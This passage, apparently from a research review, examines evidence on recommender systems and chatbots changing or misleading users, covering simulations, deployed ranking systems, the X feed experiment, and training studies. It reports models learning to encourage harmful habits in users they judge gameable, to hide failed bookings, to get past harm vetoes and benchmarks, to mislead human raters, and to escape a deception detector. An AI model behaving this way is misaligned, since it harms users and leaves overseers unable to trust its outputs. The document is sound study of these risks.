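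In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let simulated users' preferences change. In their simulator, RecLoop, a small language model played about 4,900 users of office products and 19,400 users of toys. Each user picked one of five items per cycle, and every five cycles the model rewrote the user's profile based on these choices. After 15 cycles of retraining, exposure had become more concentrated on popular items under all four recommenders. Two newer recommenders, which generate an item's code piece by piece instead of scoring whole items, generally narrowed the range of categories more slowly and made users' lists less alike than the other two did.

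RecLoop's recommenders learned only to predict the next choice, so the study examines passive feedback loops and does not test whether a recommender would learn to change its users. The simulated users also had to pick something every time, so none could stop using the system. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the users against real interaction data and ran each configuration once. They present the results as comparisons between recommenders and warn against reading them as estimates of real-world narrowing.

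*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) specifies the changes explicitly. Each simulated user has three numbers between 0 and 1, for mental reserve, satisfaction, and fit with self-image. Fixed formulas update these numbers after each item. Repetitive or demanding content, for example, lowers mental reserve. The researchers compare the simulated clicks with real logs, but the logs do not record fatigue or satisfaction, so they produce reference values by applying their own formulas to the logged clicks. Agreement with these values cannot confirm the formulas, and the researchers say that the measure shows only internal consistency.

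When a language model simulates the dynamics instead, its errors can make a recommender appear to have changed or pleased its users. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also affected what the user liked, and that this error carried over into satisfaction scores.

### Whether the result is built in

One objection to experiments such as Kasirzadeh and Evans's is that the designer builds in the weakness that the learner exploits. Suppose their polarization factor were always 1.1 and the recommender started with the information that its user was the strong left one. Showing seven right-wing items and then 23 left-wing ones would get about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing items. With a factor of 1.01, showing even one right-wing item would reduce total clicks. Manipulation increases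 clicks only if the factor is above about 1.026, so the result depends on a number that the designer chose.

The usual reply is that such experiments test the learner. Krueger and colleagues state that the users in their news simulation change "by construction", and that they are testing whether a different training method makes those users change more. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes a user's history as the combined result of a user model, a recommender, a starting history and a length of time, and calls it "tempting" to think that the user model must be very realistic. If an experimenter changes only the recommender between two runs, any difference in the results is due to the recommender, even if the simulated users are crude.

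This reply works well for the unit tests. Every learner had the same reward table, and nobody could have predicted from it that adding a selection step would make myopic agents cooperate. The reply is less convincing for the user-tampering simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose Q-learning without a neural network because it provably converges toward the best policy, so the outcome largely follows from a rule under which polarizing users increased reward. (Strictly, the proof requires a state that contains everything relevant to future clicks, and their click counts omit the user's type.) The experiment still showed that a learner could find a three-stage strategy from click counts alone, without seeing the user's opinions, which the rule doesn't establish by itself. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that their users are highly abstracted, and they would like to see a replication with the deep networks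 that commercial systems use.

The same reasoning applies to Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot users, and to the artificial users on whom Carroll and colleagues tested penalties for preference shifts. A remedy that fails in a simple simulation, as context swapping did on the news site, has a problem whether or not the users are realistic, but a remedy's success may depend on how the designer made the users respond. Experimenters could make their results easier to apply by varying how strongly users respond and reporting the strength at which a learner begins to exploit the response. For the strong left user, researchers could then test whether one opposing article makes a real person at least 2.6 percent more likely to click on articles from their own side for the rest of the session.

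## Field evidence on whether ranking systems change what users want

The designer of a simulation chooses how easily users change and how far ahead the learner looks, but researchers studying a real platform have to find out both. Companies' engineering papers give some information about how far ahead their systems look, and experiments on real people show some of the ways users change.

### What companies have deployed

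Many deployed recommenders are close to myopic. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically train the models that pick candidates for a feed on short-sighted goals, such as predicting the next item a user will choose. It adds that OneRec, a deployed system that uses reinforcement learning, is trained to agree with a separate ranking model instead of maximizing long-term reward. A recommender can therefore be trained with reinforcement learning without optimizing for the long term.

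*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a production model at YouTube that chooses among millions of videos. The model credits each video with the rewards from the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, and gives no immediate reward for a recommendation the user ignores. A video therefore gets credit if it leaves someone wanting more of the same and they watch more within that window, but not for a change of taste that takes weeks to develop. This model was one of many that nominated videos for a separate model to rank, so the learned policy did not run the whole recommender, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

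The training method also limits which sequences of recommendations the model can learn. The model trains on logs of earlier recommenders' choices. To keep its estimates stable, Chen and colleagues ignore the difference between how those recommenders continued a session and how the new one would. The model can learn that a certain video tends to precede heavy viewing. It would have more trouble learning the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender first shows unwelcome articles and gains only by changing what it shows afterwards. Regular retraining weakens this limit because it adds the new model's sessions to the logs.

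YouTube later brought reinforcement learning into the ranking stage. The system that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe orders videos by

$$\frac{p_{\text{clk}}}{p_{\text{clk}}+p_{\text{abd}}}\cdot R_{\text{lift}}$$

Here $p_{\text{clk}}$ and $p_{\text{abd}}$ are the probabilities that a user who looks at the video will click on it or abandon the page. $R_{\text{lift}}$ is the system's estimate of how much more reward will follow if the user clicks than if the user leaves. Suppose two videos each have a 10 percent chance of a click. One leads 10 percent of users to abandon the page and has a lift of 2, so it scores 1.0. The other leads 30 percent to abandon the page and has a lift of 3, so it scores 0.75. The reward is users' satisfaction with what they watch, and the lift doesn't distinguish between a video that satisfies people and one that makes them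 easier to satisfy later.

*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's test of a longer horizon in a system where bidders compete to have their items shown. The reward was 1 for a *conversion*, such as a purchase or subscription. With a discount factor of about 0.8 per day, a conversion a week later counted about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

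| System | What earns reward | How far ahead training looks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate model, 2018 | User activity on recommended videos | 4–10 hours | In production |
| YouTube ranking function, 2024 | Satisfaction with watched videos | Within the few days of user history it trains on | In production on the watch page, home page and Shorts |
| Meta auction, 2023 | Conversions | About two weeks | Six-week test |

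Meta's researchers were also working on a data system that would allow a window of up to 60 days.

Work on longer-term rewards continued in 2025 and 2026. *xMTF* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to combine predictions on a video platform and measures the result by daily watch time. At Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) tested rewards for later activity on 1.5 percent of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. One of its measures, "successful sessions", correlates with how many days people use the site. On Instagram Reels, *LIGE-GR* (2026) added an estimate of future value to how the system builds a list of videos, changed the ranking objective, and searched more candidate lists. Together, these changes improved all four reported engagement measures in a seven-day test.

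Outsiders know less about how X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts. The new ranking code it published in January 2026 shows that it scores posts by predicted user actions. But VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* reports that the company had removed the weights that determine how much a like or a reply counts, so outsiders cannot calculate which posts X favors.

### What the companies' own tests leave open

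Companies evaluate these systems with A/B tests, which give the new version to randomly chosen users. The gains at YouTube were small. Chen and colleagues' main correction raised viewing time by 0.85 percent. The first version of Wu and colleagues' ranking function raised their satisfaction measure by 0.21 percent, and a later refinement added 0.66 percent. In Meta's test, with about 40 million users in each group, conversions rose by 4 to 10 percent, although the long-term estimate made up less than 8 percent of an item's score.

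Such an increase could mean that the system got better at finding items people already wanted, or that it changed what they wanted. Xu and colleagues write that a good policy gains later conversions "by transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert." In their model, a "state" is what the system knows about a user, including the record of past interactions, so moving a user to a new state need not mean changing what the user wants. They also assume that users' interests develop independently of the recommendations. The model resembles the diagram that Kasirzadeh and Evans call naive. But assuming independence doesn't restrict what the system learns, because it trains on what real people did next, whatever their reasons.

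*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a case in which developers deliberately reward a lasting change in behavior. Maystre and colleagues' method was already in production in several parts of a listening app when they published it. One model predicts whether a user will briefly try an item, and another predicts how strong a habit the user will form of returning to it. The method rests on the hypothesis that recommendations satisfy people in the long run largely by helping them form such habits. A listener may hope for this from a podcast recommendation, but the reward is the same whether the listener welcomes the habit or regrets it.

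### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Independent researchers can change what a platform's users see, even though they can't change its training. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned them to one of two feeds, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow, while the chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

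The two feeds differed a great deal. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts each volunteer would see under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11 percent of the algorithmic feed and 27 percent of the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27 percent and 22 percent, respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The difference for liberal posts was smaller, at 33 percent and 32 percent.

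The table shows how people responded, in standard deviations. (A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.)

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
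| All views on policy and current news, conservative direction | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 41 percent of those switched to the algorithmic feed held a negative view of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed. Those switched were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

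It is harder to say whether people came to *want* different things. The seven summary measures don't include whether users wanted the posts they were shown. Policy priorities are a stated want, but they concern what the government should do, not what a feed should show. Following an account comes closer because it is a request to see more from someone, and the algorithm's effect on follows carried over to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues reconstructed the chronological feeds that participants would have had at the end of the study. Those who had used the algorithmic feed would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological one.

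When someone follows more accounts, a change in what they see can last even if their tastes stay the same. They may follow an activist after one amusing post, never unfollow, and keep seeing the activist's posts without becoming more interested in politics. More clicks on political posts would then reflect a change in their feed, not in their preferences.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off did so little partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through it, so much of the same material still reached them. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because the group that started on the algorithm was about three times as large. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect of switching off on overall political views, which rules out a reversal as large as the 0.12 gained by switching on.

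People who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default and may have been more responsive to a new feed, which could also explain the asymmetry. The result was the same after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could account for some of the asymmetry.

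### Why other experiments found no change

Most earlier experiments on ranking found little political effect. In the largest, which Gauthier and colleagues describe, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Related studies of like-minded and political content on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, and studies of YouTube and Google Search found little evidence that their algorithms put people in filter bubbles.

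The Meta experiment tested only switching algorithmic ranking off. Its result matches the right-hand column of the X table and would be expected if years of algorithmic ranking had already changed whom people followed and what they thought. When experiments take people off a platform altogether, people also stop seeing the accounts they followed there, and some of these experiments found effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

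Reranking only certain kinds of posts can also change how users feel. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. For ten days they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 consenting participants. This altered *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. More exposure to the posts also made people immediately angrier and sadder.

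The two results on affective polarization are compatible because the experiments tested different changes. Piccardi and colleagues singled out the posts most likely to cause hostility, while switching to X's own algorithm changed many things at once, replacing news with entertainment as well as promoting activists. Together the experiments suggest that a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, but that X's ranking in 2023 did not measurably do so within seven weeks.

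Some effects may also build too slowly for a short experiment to detect. In the group that started on the chronological feed, the smallest shift in overall views that Gauthier and colleagues' experiment could detect was roughly 0.08 standard deviations. A true effect of 0.02 would have been indistinguishable from zero. If that effect kept growing at the same rate for a year, it would reach about 0.15, more than the effect they did find. If it leveled off after a month, it would stay small. A seven-week experiment can't distinguish these cases. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may need much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the experiment's researchers, calls its positive results small by the usual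 conventions but notes that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

Longer experiments would still miss some effects. A randomized comparison measures the difference between two groups who live in the same society. If ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, both groups read them. If the algorithm changes one participant's mind, that person may persuade a friend in the other group. Either process would change what people want or believe without appearing as a difference between the groups.

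### From influence to incentive

The X experiment shows that an algorithmic feed changed some people's opinions, but not that X's system gained anything from the change. Opinions may have moved as a side effect of ranking posts by predicted likes and replies. The platform's owner might also prefer certain content, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences.

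Engagement rose when the algorithm was switched on, but this doesn't show that changing users' opinions increased engagement. The posts it showed were more popular to begin with, and people may have used X more because they liked the feed better from the first day. Stronger evidence would be that users whose opinions changed became more engaged afterward because of that change.

Finding no change in users' tastes also doesn't show that a recommender lacks an incentive to change them, because it may not have learned to exploit that incentive. A system can also have an incentive to change something that political surveys don't measure, such as how often people open an app or how soon they tire of a topic. YouTube and Meta reward their long-horizon systems for satisfaction and purchases, so a study of party loyalty would miss the changes those systems have an incentive to cause.

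### The data that would decide it

The platforms could separate these possibilities with experiments that outsiders can't run. A platform could train two recommenders that differ only in the rewards they count, and randomly assign users to them for a year or more. One would count later rewards as well as immediate ones, and the other only immediate ones. A third group of users would get a feed that doesn't adapt to them. Platforms that have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds may already have part of the data for this comparison.

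Every few weeks, each of the three groups would also need to see the same randomly chosen items in the same positions, since total clicks would partly reflect differences in what the groups were shown. Wu and colleagues' system already moves a random candidate to the top of the list occasionally to gather training data. Comparing the groups' clicks on the shared items would show whether their tastes had diverged. Short surveys could ask whether people wanted those items and whether they were glad to have developed the interest.

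If, after a year, users of both adaptive recommenders clicked equally often on the test items, but at a different rate from the group with the fixed feed, the recommenders would have changed people, but the longer horizon would have had no effect on that change. If the long-horizon group had moved further, in a direction that made its users' later clicks easier to get, this would be evidence that the system was exploiting an incentive to change them. If all three groups responded alike to the test items but the long-horizon system collected more clicks overall, it would most likely be choosing items that better suited users' unchanged tastes.

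A platform could check the second of these results against the system's own estimates. Meta's and YouTube's models estimate an item's future reward separately from the immediate response to it. Among items that people are equally likely to click today, engineers could pick those with the highest estimated future reward, show them to a random sample of users, and test whether those users' responses to unrelated items change more than other users' do. They would then remove the effect of such changes from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it still recommended the same items.

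## Training experiments in which language models learn to mislead or manipulate raters

Outsiders can download a small language model, train it on feedback, and compare its behavior before and after, but they can't retrain a platform's recommender. Williams and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had safety training. They used simulated users because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

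### Four simulated services

Another language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for the conversations. In each round of training, the chatbot replied to a sample of these, and a rating model took the user's point of view and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the chatbot's replies more like those in the first group and less like those in the second, then repeated the cycle.

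The four services covered 28 kinds of situation:

| Setting | Kinds of situation | What simulated users rate highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, including gambling, theft and violence | Support for the habit they are struggling with | Encouragement, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | 4, such as flights and restaurants | Replies that mention no error | Claiming success, putting the user off booking, or carrying on as if nothing had failed |
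| Action advice | 8, such as trying gambling or skipping medication | Conversations after a risky choice that turned out well | Leaving out the dangers, so that more users take the risk |
| Political questions | 4 ideologies | Agreement with their ideology | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

In action advice, the user starts out undecided about taking an action. Another model estimates from the conversation how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who do go ahead report a good experience and tend to give higher ratings afterward. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user does, whereas in therapy talk it gets them by endorsing what the user already wants.

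Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations, with the exceptions occurring in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Williams and colleagues had not expected harmful behavior to appear so quickly, because KTO can only build on responses that the model happens to produce, and safety training had made harmful responses rare.

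The booking chatbot's instructions may have contributed to its misleading behavior. They stated that users cannot see error messages and will not learn of an error unless the chatbot mentions it. They also forbade giving ticket details without a successful search. But the untrained model rarely misled anyone under the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the change.

### Finding the gameable 2 percent

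Not every user of a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users, who rated such encouragement highly, with users who rated sound advice highly. The chatbot received background notes that described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in that group and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the rest.

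The researchers also showed a model trained with 10 percent gameable users two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who is three days off methamphetamine and can barely stay awake at work. The model told the dependent version to take a small hit to get through the week, but suggested exercise or meditation to the version who was open to other ways of managing stress.

This kind of targeting maximizes reward only if the chatbot can recognize gameable users well enough. With the approval rates in the earlier invented example, encouragement earns more reward than sound advice only when a user is more than 50 percent likely to be gameable. If only 2 percent of users are gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability above 50 percent. The background notes could supply such a clue because the researchers had given the two groups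 different character traits.

In follow-up experiments, half of all users were gameable, and the clues to who they were were weaker or more arbitrary. In one, the two groups differed only in their favorite color, and the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. When the only clues were subtle differences in the opening message, it struggled to tell the groups apart in a single exchange but had no trouble with two. When the openings were identical and it had to identify gameable users during the conversation, 75 percent of its conversations with them were harmful, compared with 20 percent with other users.

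These follow-ups don't show that weak clues would be enough to target a small minority. If the 75 and 20 percent rates held in a population where 2 percent of users were gameable, only about 7 percent of the harmful conversations would be with gameable users. Most of the rest would get bad ratings, so further training would discourage the behavior. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

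### Whether real users would give such feedback

One can object here too that the designers built in the weakness the learner exploits. For example, they told the rating model that a gameable user who overspends would like the chatbot to affirm that decision. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give feedback like this in some situations. People enjoy hearing that they are right, often rate advice before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also reward bad behavior on purpose. The researchers aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and they make no claim about how often it would.

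This is a convincing argument that the risk exists, but a susceptible minority isn't sufficient by itself. The model must also be able to recognize these users, and their ratings must have enough weight in training. Selecting the best-rated conversations could provide that weight. If gameable users account for 2% of conversations and give the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples when the top sixteenth is selected. However, each simulated rating was an average over the rating model's possible scores, which removes much of the randomness of a real person's thumbs up.

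The objection is weaker against booking assistance, because no user can see the failed booking and the result doesn't depend on a special minority of users. The simulated booking tool failed every time, which a real one would not, but the chatbot would still have an incentive to hide the failures that occurred. The objection is strongest against action advice, where harmful choices lead to better ratings later. Williams and colleagues themselves call that setup unrealistic.

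### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using examples from two public collections of human judgments about harmful and harmless answers. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data.

Next, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

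- a yes-or-no question about whether the replies were harmful;
- the same question with a long list of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2;
- the yes-or-no question again, but with vetoed conversations kept as negative examples instead of being thrown away.

Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case, and the advantages of the harm score and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

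Vetoes stopped the booking chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about visiting New York in this weather. Users who no longer want a ticket won't complain about not getting one. In one conversation, a user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned worrying about the monkeys there. When the flight search failed, the veto-trained model planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. The judge let many such conversations through, although it had information that the search had failed and that the user couldn't see this, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

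The judge also often missed subtle nudges in action advice, so they stayed in the training data. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful, even though it had trained only on borderline replies that the judge considered acceptable. The more indulgent of these replies probably still got better ratings, and the model extrapolated from the difference between higher-rated and lower-rated examples to behavior more extreme than any single example. If so, a developer can't make such training safe just by deleting the worst conversations.

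### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues then checked whether public benchmarks would have exposed the trained models. Two of the benchmarks measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One tests whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The other tests whether the model gives kinder feedback on a poem or argument when the user claims to like the piece. A third benchmark counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences.

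Training on gameable feedback often left all three benchmark scores unchanged. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's benchmark scores but barely changed how it treated gameable users, so a developer who relied on the scores could wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked.

The bad behavior carried over easily to new situations of the same kind and sometimes to other services. For example, a model trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings. The benchmarks apparently lacked the cues that triggered the behavior. Having another model judge conversations like those in training worked better when the harm was blatant, but it missed subtle cases for the same reason that the vetoes did. This method also requires access to the training conversations, which outside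 testers usually don't have.

Researchers can also look for manipulation by having the model write out its reasoning before it replies. The model had not reasoned this way in training, and the researchers had to press it, in its instructions, to keep asking why it held each goal. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. In another, the model wrote that the doctors were wrong and that it was right.

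Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. In a few traces, the model stated that it aimed to exploit the user, but a monitor that searched only for such statements would miss most harmful replies. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the traces can't establish that it intended to manipulate anyone.

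The harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, though the researchers spent less effort tuning that training. Training only on the best conversations instead gave similar results, but more slowly. Conversations of up to ten exchanges did not produce significantly more harm than conversations of one or two. Training was unstable at that length, so this is weak evidence about what a better method for training on long conversations would produce.

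### Misleading human evaluators

Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The researchers trained one model, based on Llama-2-7B, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, to solve programming problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was right. The human evaluators had no part in the training. They judged answers the models gave before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

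Training required an automatic substitute for human approval. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, they first observed evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

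For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them:

| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
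| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the result. In the first row, evaluators were less accurate after training than a coin toss. If the share of correct answers stayed exactly the same, that row's figures also imply that evaluators accepted fewer of the correct answers, so the training seems to have made the model's arguments less informative as well as more persuasive.

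Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540), so they did not become careless. Depending on the setup, 71 to 90 percent of evaluators made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase.

The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led evaluators to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of them, but its mistake was easier to spot.

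Part of the programming result follows from the design, since a model rewarded for passing easy tests will satisfy people who write easy tests. But Wen and colleagues chose that reward because it resembled how people judged, and a reward model trained on those people's verdicts could learn to make the same mistakes. Models trained on correctness instead got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

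Evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which is too little time to read them carefully. Wen and colleagues did not test how evaluators with more time or skill would do, so their results apply most directly to hurried raters, who are common in practice.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On programs from the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing, so a detector that catches deliberately trained deception may still miss the kind that ordinary training produces.

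### Simulated customers, voters and followers

Sellers and campaigns can train models on what people buy or whom they support, without asking for ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, picked a favorite.

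In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the winning version. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. The table shows the share of messages flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
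|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. For example, their 188.6 percent increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. For Qwen's sales pitches, the increase amounts to about four more flagged messages out of 1,024. The trained Qwen model beat the original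 in only about 50.5 percent of sales comparisons, so it gained almost no commercial advantage that deception could explain.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used facts such as age and income instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but campaign disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Populism may not count as deception, but El and Zou treat it as harmful because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other.

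They also showed human participants pairs of product pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), which closely matches its advantage with simulated customers. Training with a simulated audience can therefore make a model's pitches appeal more to real buyers. Most of the advantage must have come from something other than misrepresentation, such as livelier writing. The judge flagged misrepresentation in only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches, and even if every one of those had won, they would have raised its share of wins only about 1.3 points above 50 percent.

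El and Zou suggest repeating the training with feedback from real people, who may know enough to recognize and penalize false claims. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers after RLHF. A buyer, however, can return a case made of the wrong material and leave a bad review. This delayed feedback could discourage false claims only if the developer includes it in the reward.

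## What happened when deployed chatbots were trained on user reactions

El and Zou suggested training with feedback from real people, and companies that run chatbots can do this on a large scale. Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have described what happened when they used such feedback, and Anthropic has studied which conversations users of its chatbot rate highly.

### Rewarding longer chats

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company made these chats longer. They trained a small reward model on logged conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and the app sent the one the reward model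 scored highest. The chatbot did not change, so the reward model could only favor tactics that already appeared in the chatbot's drafts.

Chats became up to 70 percent longer. In a 30-day test, the researchers compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
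| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened chats most did the least to bring people back. The paper's abstract links the 70 percent gain in length to a gain of more than 30 percent in retention, but the version that retained the most users lengthened chats by only 16.8 percent. (The paper still has placeholders where some numbers should be, so its details need some caution.)

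Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84 percent of ratings, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened chats by 1.2 percent, well within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues treat a long chat as a sign that the user is enjoying it and do not examine what kept people talking. A chatbot that kept users talking by pleading with them not to leave would earn the same reward as one that told an absorbing story.

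### Meta's test with hearts

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. They chose this reaction partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, a link slightly stronger than the one for thumbs up. The link doesn't show that earning Love reactions makes people stay, since people who like the chatbot may both give more of them and keep using it.

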